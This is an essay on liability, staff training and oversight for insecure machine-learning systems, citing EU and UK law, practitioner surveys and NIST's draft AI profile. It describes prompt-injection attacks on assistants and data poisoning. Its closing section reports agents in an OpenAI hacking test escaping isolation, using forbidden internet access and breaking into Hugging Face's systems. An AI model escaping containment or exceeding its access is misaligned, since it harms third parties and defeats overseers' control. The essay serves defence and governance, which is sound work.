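Proving a defect in an ML model could be very hard for an ordinary person. Under the directive, once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the company can then try to rebut the presumption. According to the directive's preamble, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics.

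Prompt injection will be a difficult case for these rules. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence doesn't fit prompt injection, which is widely known even though nobody can fully fix it. Nor can a warning make a defective product safe. However, a court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect complete resistance to prompt injection, in which case an assistant with sensible limits on its permissions might not be defective.

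The directive's main limit is the kinds of loss it covers. It compensates only natural persons, meaning people and not companies.

| Loss after an attack on an ML product | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A hijacked household robot injures a visitor | Yes |
| A hijacked assistant destroys a family's only copies of its photos | Yes |
| The same assistant destroys a company's customer files | No, because the data is professional |
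| An assistant reveals a patient's diagnosis | Not by itself, though data protection law may help |
| An agent sends someone's savings to a thief | No, because the loss is purely financial |

None of the 1,000 deployers in the earlier example could use the directive to recover its $500,000, and a company such as Hugging Face could not use it to recover the cost of a break-in. The directive therefore gives developers a reason to prevent injuries and damage to private property, but contracts and national law determine who bears most of the commercial cost of insecure ML.

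### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that could have filled part of this gap. It would have helped victims who sued under national fault rules, which can cover losses that product liability leaves out. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused what its AI system did.

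The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, Members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Socialists and Greens wanted AI companies to be liable like other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines don't compensate victims.

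Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wanted a new law to cover testing and development as well. Jahangir (2026) notes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have intensified the debate over harm before commercial deployment. A manufacturer isn't liable under the Product Liability Directive if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. An agent that escapes from a test at an American laboratory could therefore fall outside the directive, even if it damages a European's computer.

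### Contracts that move the cost

Companies can often decide by contract which of them bears a loss, and a limit on the developer's liability can remove its financial reason to make its model safer. In the earlier example, suppose the contract limits the developer's liability to $20,000 per incident. The fix would prevent 20 of the 30 incidents each year, saving the developer only $400,000, so it would no longer spend $2 million on the fix. The limit would have to exceed $100,000 per incident before the fix saved the developer more than it cost.

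A large customer may be able to negotiate a higher liability limit, but a small deployer usually has to accept the standard terms or go without the product. The Product Liability Directive stops companies from using contracts to limit or exclude what they owe an injured person. It also lets a small software firm agree with a manufacturer that uses its software that the manufacturer won't seek repayment from the firm. The injured person can still claim in full, but the manufacturer bears the cost.

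Companies outside the ML supply chain also shift risk onto customers. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who gave their login details to an AI agent would bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The bank has a reasonable case, because it neither chose the agent nor set its limits. But a customer who loses money this way can't claim against the agent's maker under the Product Liability Directive, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. The customer would have to rely on the maker's terms or national law.

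### The UK's pledge to consult

The UK has mostly relied on voluntary codes for software security. In its budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on insecure technology and "consider where liability for cyber breaches should sit". Martin describes this as the first formal pledge of its kind by a British government. The pledge, one bullet point in a 166-page document, left open which department would lead the work and whether the result might be a right to sue, new legal duties for software companies, or both.

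A separate review by the Law Commission of England and Wales is further along. Its consultation, which runs from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, proposes extending the definition of a product in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 to software and AI systems. This would mainly help individuals, because the Act covers injuries and damage to private property. The extended Act wouldn't cover most losses of the kind caused by the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover, which cost the British economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Liability for such losses would depend on the government's own consultation, where software companies are likely to resist it. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, has argued that such measures would stifle innovation.

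### The case against strict liability

American law will probably rely on negligence unless legislators change it. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told Axios that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they saw AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company had been careless in testing, releasing or monitoring its system. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* points out that this may get easier, because each new break-in by an agent makes the next one more foreseeable. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that by the end of September 2026, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was legally unsettled.

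A negligence rule can sometimes prevent as much harm as strict liability. A court that knew the figures in the earlier example would probably find it unreasonable not to spend $2 million to prevent $10 million in losses. The $5 million a year in losses that would remain after the fix would stay with the deployers under negligence but move to the developer under strict liability. The developer could then add $5,000 to each deployer's bill, so the deployers would pay either way. Strict liability makes more difference to outsiders, who would otherwise bear losses from a product they never bought.

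In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it takes better account of a model's benefits to people other than its developer. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes, but earns only part of the benefit, may hold back a model that would do more good than harm. Ramakrishnan would also make negligence easier to prove. If a model did something that closely resembled a crime, such as hacking a company, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. This would give outsiders some of the protection that Weil wants from strict liability.

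A more troubling objection to liability of any kind is Ramakrishnan's warning that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating new risks and telling others about them, because what they find could become evidence against them. Governments and customers depend heavily on developers for this information, so liability could make it harder to prevent the next incident. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't replace regulation before harm occurs.

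Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, warns that strict liability might also push AI companies into their customers' businesses. A developer that had to pay for every deployer's mistakes might prefer to sell finished products itself, so that it could control their permissions.

#### Open-source work

Kahn also warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. A developer that sells access to a model can raise its price to cover expected claims, watch for misuse and cut off a dangerous customer, but someone who publishes a model for free can do none of these things. If the 1,000 deployers in the example had downloaded a free model, strict liability would leave its developer with an expected bill of $15 million a year and no income to pay it. A university or small research group would probably stop publishing models.

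Exempting all open models would let a company avoid liability for a dangerous model by giving it away. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, compares such an exemption to the discredited idea that charities should be immune from lawsuits. A charity that runs a free ambulance still has to maintain the brakes, and Choi argues that people who donate code or models should likewise take due care. Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, proposes holding open and proprietary systems to the same standards, with a narrow exception for genuine non-commercial research.

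The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the free component. This protects volunteers and still gives victims someone to claim against. It is less clear how the exemption applies to a large company that releases a model for free but hopes to profit from its popularity.

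The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes making whoever deploys a model liable, so that a company couldn't avoid liability by choosing an open model. This works if the deployer has money or insurance. If a teenager runs a downloaded agent at home and it destroys a stranger's files, the victim would have a claim against someone who may be unable to pay.

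## Awareness and training

Liability can give a company a reason to take precautions, but its staff can only take the precautions they know about. In the clinic example, the technician who let the inbox assistant read every diagnosis and send mail may never have heard of prompt injection. An awareness programme teaches people which attacks threaten the systems they work with, why the attacks matter and what to do about them. *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems* (Boenisch, Battis and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines awareness to include knowing about threats and countermeasures and understanding why they are important.

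AI literacy is broader than security awareness and covers using AI sensibly, for instance by knowing that a chatbot can invent facts. Professional skill is narrower and deeper, because it means being able to do the security work oneself. At a clinic that uses an AI assistant to draft replies, a receptionist with AI literacy would check the drafts for invented appointment times. A receptionist with security awareness would also know that a letter can contain instructions meant for the assistant, and whom to call about a suspicious one. The clinic's technician needs the skill to restrict the assistant's permissions and test whether the restrictions work. People can have one kind of knowledge without the others. An experienced ML engineer, for example, may know nothing about poisoning attacks.

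### What the standard and the AI Act require

Raising awareness is the first principle in the UK government's code and in ETSI's European standard. An organisation that follows either document has to:

- include AI security in its cyber security training, and update the content when serious new threats appear
- tailor that training to each person's role
- require all staff to keep up with the latest AI-related threats and, where available, the ways to reduce them
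- train its developers in secure coding and system design for AI

The documents also recommend sending updates through several channels, such as bulletins and newsletters.

ETSI's guide suggests a basic course on how AI works, the main threats, the relevant regulations and how to report a concern. The rest of the training depends on the system. Staff who work on a chatbot learn about leaks of confidential information and about relying too heavily on its answers, while a team that builds a fraud detector learns about poisoning, evasion and model theft. For a small organisation that releases an open model, the guide suggests only that people teach themselves from published material. Its examples of training by role cover engineers, security chiefs, risk officers and IT operations staff, but not the people who buy AI systems.

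None of the provisions under this principle requires an organisation to check whether people have learned from the training. A company could show each department a short video every year, file the attendance list and claim with some justification that it complies.

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but the Digital Omnibus weakened it. The original text required providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI systems for them. The new text, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares with the original, requires only "measures to support the development of AI literacy" and adds that companies don't have to guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates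 the change to 27 July 2026 and describes the duty as relaxed but still mandatory. The new wording was a compromise. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council, which represents the member states, wanted a purely voluntary approach and Parliament wanted a more prescriptive one.

A company would probably still break Article 4 if it offered its staff no training or guidance, but a mediocre course would probably be enough to comply. The measures must take account of what staff already know, where they will use the system and on whom, so giving a hospital's doctors and billing clerks the same one-hour course would be hard to defend. The Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply.

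Unlike Articles 15 and 26, Article 4 isn't limited to high-risk systems, so it applies to the clinic, whose inbox assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules. But the Act's definition of AI literacy refers to the "opportunities and risks of AI and possible harm", without mentioning attacks. A course on invented answers and biased decisions might satisfy Article 4 without covering prompt injection. The European standard covers attacks, but it is voluntary.

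### What practitioners knew before ChatGPT

Four studies published between 2020 and 2022 asked people who build or run ML systems what they knew about attacks. All four ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so their results are a historical baseline.

Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for security at each of 28 organisations. Only five organisations reported a working knowledge of attacks on ML. One security analyst worried mainly about targeted phishing and malware, and said attacks on ML looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular ML toolkits were already secure against manipulation, perhaps because large companies publish them.

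According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 organisations lacked the right tools. The figure in its detailed results is 22 of 25, which excludes three government bodies that didn't answer satisfactorily. The sample left out start-ups, and 22 of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and health care. One would expect such organisations to know more than most, which makes the low level of knowledge more striking.

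Boenisch and colleagues ran an online survey from July to October 2020. Of the 1,471 people who opened it, 94 finished. The researchers excluded students, which left 83 practitioners. The survey named and briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion, but 24% of the practitioners had never heard of any of them. Knowledge tended to increase with years of ML experience, but not with level of degree. About two-thirds considered it important to secure their models, but they knew no more about attacks than the others. Only 30% had learned about ML security or privacy at university, while most had picked it up through practice or self-study.

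The survey's respondents were unpaid volunteers who read in the introduction that it was about security and privacy awareness. People with no interest in the subject probably closed the page, so awareness among practitioners in general may have been even lower than among the respondents. Most respondents worked in Europe.

Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2022) interviewed 15 practitioners at European start-ups, for about 40 minutes each, to learn how they think about attacks (*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*). Each participant described a real project, drew the steps from data to finished model and marked where an attacker might interfere. The interviewers then described specific attacks and asked how these might apply to the project.

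Many of the 15 participants confused attacks on ML with ordinary computer security threats. When asked about altered inputs that fool a model, one talked about access keys. Another took "backdoor" to mean malicious code in a software library, although the researchers meant behaviour hidden in the model. Seven doubted that anyone would have the motive or ability to attack their systems. Four considered ML security somebody else's responsibility, with one pointing to "other teams" and another to the client.

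Several participants also had useful defences without realising it. Some had people checking the data or the model's output to improve quality, which also makes poisoning harder. A manager who doesn't know this might remove the checks to save money.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners in at least 26 countries. While 82% reported knowledge of ML, only 34.5% reported knowledge of security and 28.7% knowledge of attacks on ML. About 17% said someone had got round one of their AI systems, but only five described something the researchers could classify as an attack on ML. In one case, workers labelling training data stalled or sabotaged the work because they feared losing their jobs to automation. In two others, the respondents doubted that anyone had acted deliberately.

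Respondents who knew about attacks on ML were more worried about them. The researchers also found a statistical link between this knowledge and the number of defences in place. Knowledge may not be the cause, since people may learn about attacks because their company already takes them seriously. Self-reported concern is also an imperfect measure. Some respondents said they were highly concerned about an invented attack, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model, although its average rating was lower than those of the real attacks.

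### Has awareness risen?

Three surveys measured awareness in different ways, so their figures can't be joined into a trend. Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations about working knowledge, and their 2020 figure was 5 of 28. Grosse and colleagues asked individuals to rate themselves, and their 2022 figure was nearly 29%. In the survey by Boenisch and colleagues, 76% had heard of at least one attack, which is a much easier test to pass.

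For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. Five of the 12 had found vulnerabilities in ML projects they worked on. Those with education or work experience in security were more concerned about attacks on ML, but those with education or experience in ML itself were not. With so few people, one or two different answers could change this result, and the researchers describe some of their evidence as exploratory. They also misreport the earlier survey by Boenisch and colleagues as interviews with 72 people, when the original paper analyses 83 questionnaires.

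More people have probably heard of prompt injection now than in 2022, because far more people use chatbots and government agencies have published warnings, but none of these studies measured that. Repeating the 2020 survey questions would also miss much of the present problem, since an engineer could recognise all four of the older attacks and still connect an assistant to an inbox without considering what a hostile email might make it do.

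### Does training change behaviour?

No published controlled trial appears to have tested whether ML security training makes people build or use systems more safely. Such a trial would give the training to randomly chosen engineers and later compare their systems with those of engineers who did not receive it.

Kakkad and colleagues came closest to testing a course. They gave 15 students two capture-the-flag challenges, in which players solve a security puzzle to reveal a hidden code. In one, the students fed sentences to a text classifier until its confidence was high on six test cases. In the other, they poisoned the training data of a bakery's chatbot so that it would mistake the shop's best-selling cookie for another product. The students had 15 minutes for each challenge.

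After the exercise, more students agreed that ML and security were connected, and more thought such challenges were a good way to learn about subjects like ML. They became slightly less enthusiastic about the format as a way to learn security. The study had no comparison group and did not check whether the students later built safer systems. Almost all had played similar games before, and the recruitment notice had asked for people keen on security or on such challenges. The exercise may be a good one, but the results show only that it changed some opinions among people who already liked the format.

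In studies of ordinary programming that Boenisch and colleagues review, computer science students put functionality before security, and used security measures much more often when the task explicitly asked for them. Even students who knew about secure practices didn't always write secure code. In a laboratory study, a well-designed programming interface steered developers towards choices that protected privacy. A company might therefore achieve more by writing "limit the assistant's permissions" into the task, or by making narrow permissions the default, than by sending its engineers on a general course.

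The largest relevant experiment is a randomised trial of phishing training at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California, published in 2025 by Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues. Over eight months, they sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees. Employees who fell for a message saw a training page, while those in a control group saw an error page. Across the different kinds of training, the trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The researchers also found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and whether they fell for the messages.

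Most people spent less than a minute on the training page. Those who completed an interactive version were 19% less likely to fall for later phishing messages, but they chose to complete it and may have been more careful to begin with. The content of the message mattered far more than the training. Fewer than 2% of recipients fell for one campaign, while more than 30% fell for another about the organisation's holiday policy.

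Even a real improvement of this size does little to protect an organisation that a single mistake can harm. Suppose 50 employees each receive a malicious request, and each independently has a 10% chance of approving it. The chance that at least one approves is 99.5%. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one approves is still 98.7%. A rule that stops the system from carrying out such requests would protect the organisation however many employees approved them.

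The phishing result probably applies best to ordinary users of AI assistants, and it may even be too optimistic for them. A person reading a phishing email has some chance of noticing a strange address, but prompt injection targets the model, so the user may see nothing wrong. Unlike the employees at UC San Diego Health, who could read the messages that deceived them, the clinic's receptionists could not see white text on a white background.

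The result applies less well to engineers. There are fewer of them, their training can last days, and one trained engineer can narrow an assistant's permissions for everyone who uses it. An engineer's good decision can also protect the system until someone changes it, whereas the hospital's employees had to choose correctly every time a message arrived. Training engineers therefore seems more promising, though nobody has shown by experiment that it works. The trial measured whether people fell for messages, so it provides little evidence about whether training helps them report an attack quickly.

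### What each role needs to learn

**An ML engineer** should learn by examining a system they work on. Bieringer and colleagues found that practitioners often think in terms of whole workflows, while most research on attacks concerns a single model. A trainer could ask the engineer to draw the clinic's assistant, including the inbox, the patient records and the mail system, and to mark every place where an outsider can put text or data into it. The engineer would then try to attack a test copy and repair what failed. This would also help the engineer distinguish ordinary security from ML security, because they would see that encrypting the patient records does not protect them from an assistant that has permission to read them.

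The course should also address common reasons for ignoring the problem. One engineer told Bieringer and colleagues that poisoning wasn't really a concern because the company hadn't seen much of it. But poisoned data is hard to notice, so not having seen an attack is weak evidence that none has happened.

Buyers need to know what to ask a supplier, but they don't need to know how to poison a model. Useful questions include which threats the supplier can't resolve, what tests it has run, whether it will announce changes to the model, and what the product can do if someone takes control of it. Buyers also need to learn not to assume that a large supplier has taken care of everything. One respondent to Siva Kumar and colleagues used a cloud ML service and expected the provider to supply robust algorithms. A practitioner in the survey by Boenisch and colleagues hoped that a cloud company's default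 security would be enough.

A buyer who has done this training should be able to notice what is missing from a supplier's answer. For example, if the clinic asks how an assistant resists prompt injection and the supplier replies that it encrypts all data, the supplier hasn't answered the question.

Incident responders know how to deal with a stolen password or an infected laptop, but an attack on an ML system may leave different evidence, such as a strange document in an inbox or a gradual change in a model's answers. Grosse and colleagues found that practitioners often couldn't tell whether a failure was an attack or an innocent mistake. Responders should therefore learn to save the inputs, outputs and model version before anyone changes the system, and to cut off the system's permissions even if the cause isn't yet clear.

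Without practice, a responder may first face such an attack during a real emergency. The clinic could hold a one-hour rehearsal with its own assistant. Someone would plant a harmless hidden instruction in a test letter, and the responder would have to find the letter, disconnect the mail system and list the records the assistant had opened. Timing the exercise and repeating it six months later would give the clinic better evidence of readiness than an attendance list.

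**An ordinary user** needs the least, and a long course would probably go unread. Most users can manage with a few rules:

- Don't give an AI system confidential information that your employer hasn't approved for it.
- Treat any unexpected request from an assistant to send, pay or delete something as suspicious, even if the assistant gives a good reason.
- If the assistant does something strange, stop using it and tell a named person straight away.

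Showing users one example of a hidden instruction would help, because many people will not otherwise guess that a document can contain commands for the software reading it.

### Does training shift the blame?

Critics of security training can object that it makes employees responsible for faults they didn't create. For example, a developer might release a model that obeys hidden instructions, a company might give it access to sensitive records, and both might tell the company's receptionist to be careful. If records leak, the company can use the receptionist's training certificate to argue that the receptionist was at fault.

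Parts of the standard could encourage organisations to shift responsibility onto staff and users. An organisation has to "require all staff to maintain awareness" of the latest threats, but it could do this by adding a line to their contracts. Warnings about unresolved threats pass from developer to deployer to users. These are useful, but they also let each sender say later that it gave a warning, and the users, who receive them last, have the least power to change the system.

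Training staff well isn't enough to comply with the standard. Developers and deployers must also design systems to withstand attacks and limit those systems' permissions. But a training course is cheaper than a redesign and easier to prove, so a company under pressure may train its staff and postpone the redesign.

The objection is much weaker for engineers and buyers. People's decisions caused the faults in the clinic's assistant, and the technician might have decided differently after learning about prompt injection. Refusing to train such people because the fault lies in the design would leave the design as it is. They also shift responsibility themselves. For example, some practitioners told Bieringer and colleagues that ML security was a matter for the client or another team.

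A fair employer would therefore ask whether someone could have noticed an attack and had the power to stop it before holding them responsible for missing it. The receptionist could not see the white text and had not chosen the assistant's permissions, so the leak would not have been their fault even if they had taken a course. The technician had the power to prevent the leak, but if the clinic never taught them about the risk, its managers bear much of the responsibility. Punishing the receptionist would also make other employees less likely to report strange letters, contrary to the standard's recommendation that organisations encourage staff to report risks.

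## Staffing and oversight inside the organisation

At the clinic, one technician built the inbox assistant, decided it was safe and would have been the person to switch it off. These are three different jobs. The first is to secure the system by limiting permissions, filtering data and fixing weaknesses. The second is to test the system and read its logs to check whether that work was good enough. The third is to hold the authority to switch the system off without first persuading someone who wants to keep it running.

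Combining these jobs causes predictable problems. An engineer who tests their own system will mostly try the attacks they have already defended against. A manager who has promised a launch date has a reason to doubt warnings. But separating the jobs can also fail if the people who notice problems don't report them to the person with the authority to stop the system.

Stopping a system usually takes less expertise than securing or checking it. A clinic receptionist who couldn't test an AI assistant for prompt injection could still press a button to disconnect it from the mail system when it behaves oddly. Even an organisation with no ML specialist can let several people stop a system, if it accepts that they will sometimes do so unnecessarily.

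### Four ways to organise the work

A firm can assign ML security to its existing security team, to the team that builds its models, or to a joint team. It can also have a separate team attack its systems to find weaknesses, a practice called red teaming. There is little systematic evidence comparing these arrangements, but what each team sees and what its managers reward suggest where it will be weak.

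| Arrangement | What it tends to notice | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security team | Intruders, stolen passwords, unusual network traffic | Strange model behaviour that breaks no ordinary security rule |
| ML team | Changes in a model's answers or methods | Signs of a break-in, and weaknesses outside the model |
| Joint team | Problems that show up partly in the model and partly in the network | Mistakes in its own design |
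| Separate attack-testing team | Weaknesses that the builders didn't think of | Problems that arise between tests |

Suppose a bank uses an agent to resolve customers' complaints, and the agent starts reading an unrelated staff database. The security team sees an approved machine using a valid password and closes the alert. The ML team sees that the agent has resolved more complaints than usual and is pleased. Neither team is alarmed, because each sees only half of the evidence.

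A joint team would have a better chance of combining the two halves. It would also help with a problem Bieringer and colleagues found at start-ups, where some engineers thought ML security was another team's job. However, people who design a system's defences together may have the same blind spots, and they usually work to the same deadline. A joint team is also hard to staff. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), written for a public working session, points out that managing AI assets takes different expertise from traditional cybersecurity.

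Attack testers provide an independent check, but they can test only what their employer puts in scope, and a new version of the model may come out the week after they finish. Their findings also have no effect unless someone is required to act on them. If the testers report to the head of the product they are testing, that person can put off dealing with a serious finding until after the launch.

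A firm that can afford it should probably use a joint team for daily work and a separate team for testing, with the testers reporting to someone who isn't responsible for the launch. The firm also has to decide who may stop a system outside working hours, since setting up these teams doesn't settle that.

### Too few people with the skills

ISC2, a professional association for security workers, surveyed more than 16,000 of them for its 2025 workforce study. Of those surveyed, 59% reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier. They most often said their teams needed AI skills (41%), ahead of cloud security (36%). A third said their organisations lacked the resources to staff their security teams adequately.

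These survey figures suggest that most firms will struggle to hire an expert for each of the three jobs, but they don't show how many ML security jobs are vacant. A security worker who says the team needs AI skills may want someone to protect the firm's models, or someone who can use AI to sort through alerts. The respondents were also security workers, who may be more likely than their finance directors to think that their teams need more people.

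A small organisation can spread the jobs among the people it has. The clinic's technician could do the security work, and the clinic could pay an outside tester to check it twice a year. Any member of staff could stop the assistant, but restarting it would need the agreement of both the technician and the practice manager. The stricter rule for restarting makes sense because a premature restart could leak the records again, while an unnecessary stop would only mean that staff type their own replies for an afternoon.

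### What NIST's draft profile asks

NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary list of 106 outcomes for organisations to aim for, such as knowing which suppliers they depend on. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft numbered IR 8596, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) note what AI changes about each outcome. They also rate each outcome's priority in each of the profile's three areas as 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 ("foundational", which they distinguish from low priority). They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective.

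The table shows some of the outcomes on roles, oversight and suppliers. It leaves out the third area, Thwart, which concerns attackers who use AI.

| Outcome | What the draft adds for AI | Securing AI systems | Using AI for defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make roles and authority clear | Make a human responsible for an AI system's actions | 3 | 1 |
| Provide enough resources | Give staff enough authority, budget and training to manage AI systems | 2 | 2 |
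| Include security in hiring and staff management | Write down the roles and skills needed to manage AI systems | 1 | 3 |
| Keep the security strategy up to date | Review it more often, because the risks change quickly | 2 | 2 |
| Evaluate how well risk management works | For automated defences, measure errors and how often people override them | 3 | 2 |
| Manage supplier risk throughout the relationship | For automated defences, watch suppliers' models and data for signs of compromise | 1 | 1 |
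| Include suppliers in incident planning | For automated defences, plan with suppliers for poisoning and other attacks | 2 | 3 |

Making a human responsible for an AI system's actions gets the highest priority when the system defends a network and the lowest when a firm is securing its AI systems in general. The highest ranking makes sense because an automated defence can block a customer or shut down a service by itself. But a coding or research agent can also act by itself, so the lowest ranking is hard to justify.

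A person can be responsible for a system without having the power to stop it. A company could name a junior engineer as responsible for an agent and still expect that engineer to ask the product director before switching it off. The draft's outcome on resources includes giving staff sufficient authority, but none of its four outcomes on roles mentions the power to stop a system.

Counting overrides is useful, but the number needs careful interpretation. Suppose a bank's analysts reverse 30% of an automated system's decisions in January and 2% in June. The system may have improved, or the analysts may have stopped checking. The bank could find out by having someone else re-examine a random sample of the decisions the analysts approved.

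Megas and colleagues want buyers to treat the origin of data as seriously as the origin of software and hardware. Before signing a contract, a buyer should check that the supplier's training methods and data are open to inspection. A government department might insist on this, but a clinic buying access to a large company's model probably can't. The draft also recommends checking the terms of service to see who owns the data and what the supplier may do with it, which even a small buyer can do.

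### Separating developers, deployers and users

NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the draft. Many commenters wanted the draft to recognise that developers, deployers and users have different responsibilities, as the UK code and the European standard already do. NIST held three online working sessions in the spring of 2026 and devoted part of the last one, on 12 May, to this problem.

NIST offered two ways to add roles to the profile. The first was a single matrix near the start showing which responsibilities the roles share. NIST preferred the second, which was to attach roles to individual recommendations, using four groups: developers, deployers, end users and "governance", meaning the managers, senior leaders and board members who hold legal authority over the organisation.

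A company could use these groups to make a chart of who does each task, who answers for it, whom they must consult and whom they must inform. It could then show an auditor that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". NIST also recognised that real companies divide work in many different ways, so a fixed list of roles could make the profile complicated and rigid.

Including governance as a role improves on the lists in the UK code and the European standard, which don't separate an organisation's leaders from its engineers. But a chart of tasks works best for tasks that people have foreseen. If a researcher notices an agent doing something nobody imagined, the chart may have no row for it, so it also needs a general rule about whom to tell.

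The participants also considered how to divide accountability along the supply chain. Some commenters wanted the profile to recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, datasets and other components in a product. Others thought the standards and tools were too immature. NIST favoured a short minimum list that would supplement existing software inventories. This would help a deployer find out whether its product contains a compromised model, but it wouldn't determine whether the deployer or the supplier has to fix it.

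The profile has since changed its name but has not advanced to the next draft. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" and "AI" with "SI", according to Dickey in *AI by any other name?* The order left existing legal definitions unchanged. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and still linked to the 2025 draft under its old title. NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026. Some agencies still use "AI", according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, so readers may need to search for both names.

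Responsibilities during an incident are also unsettled. NIST held a workshop on incident management on 14 May 2026. Its bulletin on the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

### What a board has to do

A company's directors don't usually configure firewalls or test models. Their job is to decide how much risk the company will accept, pay for the necessary protection and find out whether it works. The UK government's Cyber Governance Code of Practice, published in April 2025, sets out these duties for the boards of medium and large organisations. Like the UK's code for AI, it is voluntary. It covers cyber risk in general and has five parts:

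- **Risk management.** The board agrees which senior people own cyber risks, defines how much risk is acceptable and makes sure that managers assess suppliers.
- **Strategy.** It makes sure that the company has a security strategy and enough resources to carry it out.
- **People.** It promotes a culture in which security matters, and directors take training themselves.
- **Incidents.** It makes sure that the company has a response plan, rehearses it at least once a year and reviews what went wrong after an incident.
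- **Assurance and oversight.** It gives named executives and directors ownership of security, receives formal reports at least quarterly and talks regularly with the head of security.

A board that followed the code could still overlook ML. Its quarterly report might show how many laptops are up to date but omit that the research department has given an agent internet access. Directors could prevent this by asking for a list of the systems that can act without human approval and the name of the person who can stop each one at any hour. They could also base the annual rehearsal on an agent and time how long it takes to switch off.

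Quarterly reports are too infrequent for a board to control an agent directly. Less than seven weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the break-in at Hugging Face. A board has to decide in advance who can stop a system, because the damage may be done before the board next meets.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of its models' hacking ability when the models escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. The timeline below draws on OpenAI's public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the longer technical report it published the same day.

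| Date in 2026 | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using an improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads on-call staff to a hacking test whose agents are using the message board. They advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, OpenAI opens a security incident. Responders find that someone or something has taken administrator-level control of the service, and take it offline |
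| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation, but nobody yet connects it with Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, tells Hugging Face and blocks the test |
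| 21 July | OpenAI publicly admits its involvement |

The leaders who handled the 5 July incident didn't know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant, so they treated the episode as a compromised service that needed repair. The repair was competent but limited. Staff removed shared passwords, blocked the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker. Two days after opening the incident, OpenAI resumed tests with models that had already shown they would look for ways around its restrictions.

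The public summary describes the late-May sighting and acknowledges weaknesses in how OpenAI escalated and responded to early warnings. The technical report adds an episode on 27 June, which the summary omits and which is harder to explain. Security responders noticed the message board that day, but eight days later the leaders of incident detection and response still didn't know about it. Putting ML researchers and security staff on a joint team might have helped with the May warning, but in late June security staff already had the information and it still didn't reach those leaders.

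All three jobs went wrong in some way. OpenAI had tested and validated the isolated environment, but the models found weaknesses that the testing had missed. It had systems that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but didn't run them on these tests. On 27 June, people who knew about the activity let the test continue. The report doesn't identify whom the on-call staff were advising, or explain their reasons.

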